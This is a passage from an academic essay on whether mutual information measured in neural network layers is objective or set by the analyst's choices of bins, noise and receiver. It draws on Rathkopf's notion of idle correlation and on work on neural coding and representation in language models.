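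A mutual information value alone does not show what the information is about. Rathkopf (2017), in *Neural Information and the Problem of Objectivity*, points out that two strings of symbols can transmit the same number of bits and have different meanings. If the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 are equally likely, a unit that reveals only the sign carries 1 bit, and so does a unit that reveals only whether the number is odd. To describe the content, one has to say which inputs a layer groups together, and the question is whether the network or the analyst determines that grouping.

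Information is relative to a resolution but still objective, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference. Once an analyst has stated the inputs and the bins, anyone can repeat the calculation on the same network and get the same value. But this is true of every bin width. At 30 bins, the layers of the tanh network in the 12-bit task lose information, while at machine precision most of them keep all 12 bits. Both results are objective, and neither is a better description of the content. Plotting the information against bin width would avoid having to choose a width. However, rescaling a ReLU network can shift the whole curve without changing any output, so some of what the curve describes has no effect on what the network does.

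Rathkopf uses the term "idle correlation" for a real correlation that nothing downstream exploits. He argues that information should be measured at the resolution the receiver can use. He imagines an animal with a sensory neuron that has one response for bright light, one for dusk and one for dark, with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼. The neuron gives 1.5 bits about the light. If the motor neuron that receives its signals cannot tell the responses for dusk and dark apart, Rathkopf counts only 1 bit. Although the value depends on the receiver, he considers it objective when the neuron's function is clear, because the receiver is a mechanism that biologists can observe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar requirement in Harding's work on language models, where one of her criteria for a representation is that the system uses the information to perform its task.

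Applying this view to a trained network still requires researchers to decide which differences count as usable, even though they know every weight of the receiver. If any change in the output counts, a tanh network generally uses every difference between its inputs, and I(X;T) returns to log₂ N. If only a change in the predicted class counts, all activations that lead to the same prediction are treated as one. The measured information is then the entropy of the predictions, which is the same for every layer, so all the layers would fall on a single point in the information plane.

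In a workable version between these extremes, the analyst would choose the noise by its effect on the output. The analyst would still have to decide what form the noise takes and how large an effect is acceptable, such as a drop in accuracy of one percentage point. The resolution would also depend on the task. Rathkopf concedes that no single estimate is final for a neuron with several functions that experimenters cannot separate, and a language model has a great many functions. *Representation in large language models* objects that defining a representation partly by its task makes such descriptions less general, and so less explanatory.

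The measured value depends on both the network and the analyst's choices. The analyst chooses the edges of the bins and the probabilities of the inputs, and a layer passes on neither. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) makes a similar argument about neuroscience. It argues that when neuroscientists say a neuron encodes something, the code depends on details of the experiment that the neuron's response does not carry. The most sceptical answer is that the measure describes only the analyst's model of the network, but the control with shuffled labels contradicts this. The narrow network's routing information fell from 1.95 to 1.41 bits although the method and the test data were the same, so the difference came from the network.

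A description that depends on an observer can still be useful. *Information, Cognition, and Objectivity* (2021) argues that informational descriptions can explain how brains work even if information depends on minds. It also argues that one adequate kind of objectivity comes from how normal receivers respond. For a layer in a network, the most natural receiver is the rest of the network, which leads back to Rathkopf's view.

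For claims about content, the best of these standards is to count only the differences that later layers use, because this excludes differences that have no effect on what the network does. Few of the values in the dispute meet this standard, because most researchers did not choose their bins or noise according to what later layers can use. Values from the quantized networks of Lorenzen and colleagues come closer, but a later layer in those networks may still not use some of the differences it receives.
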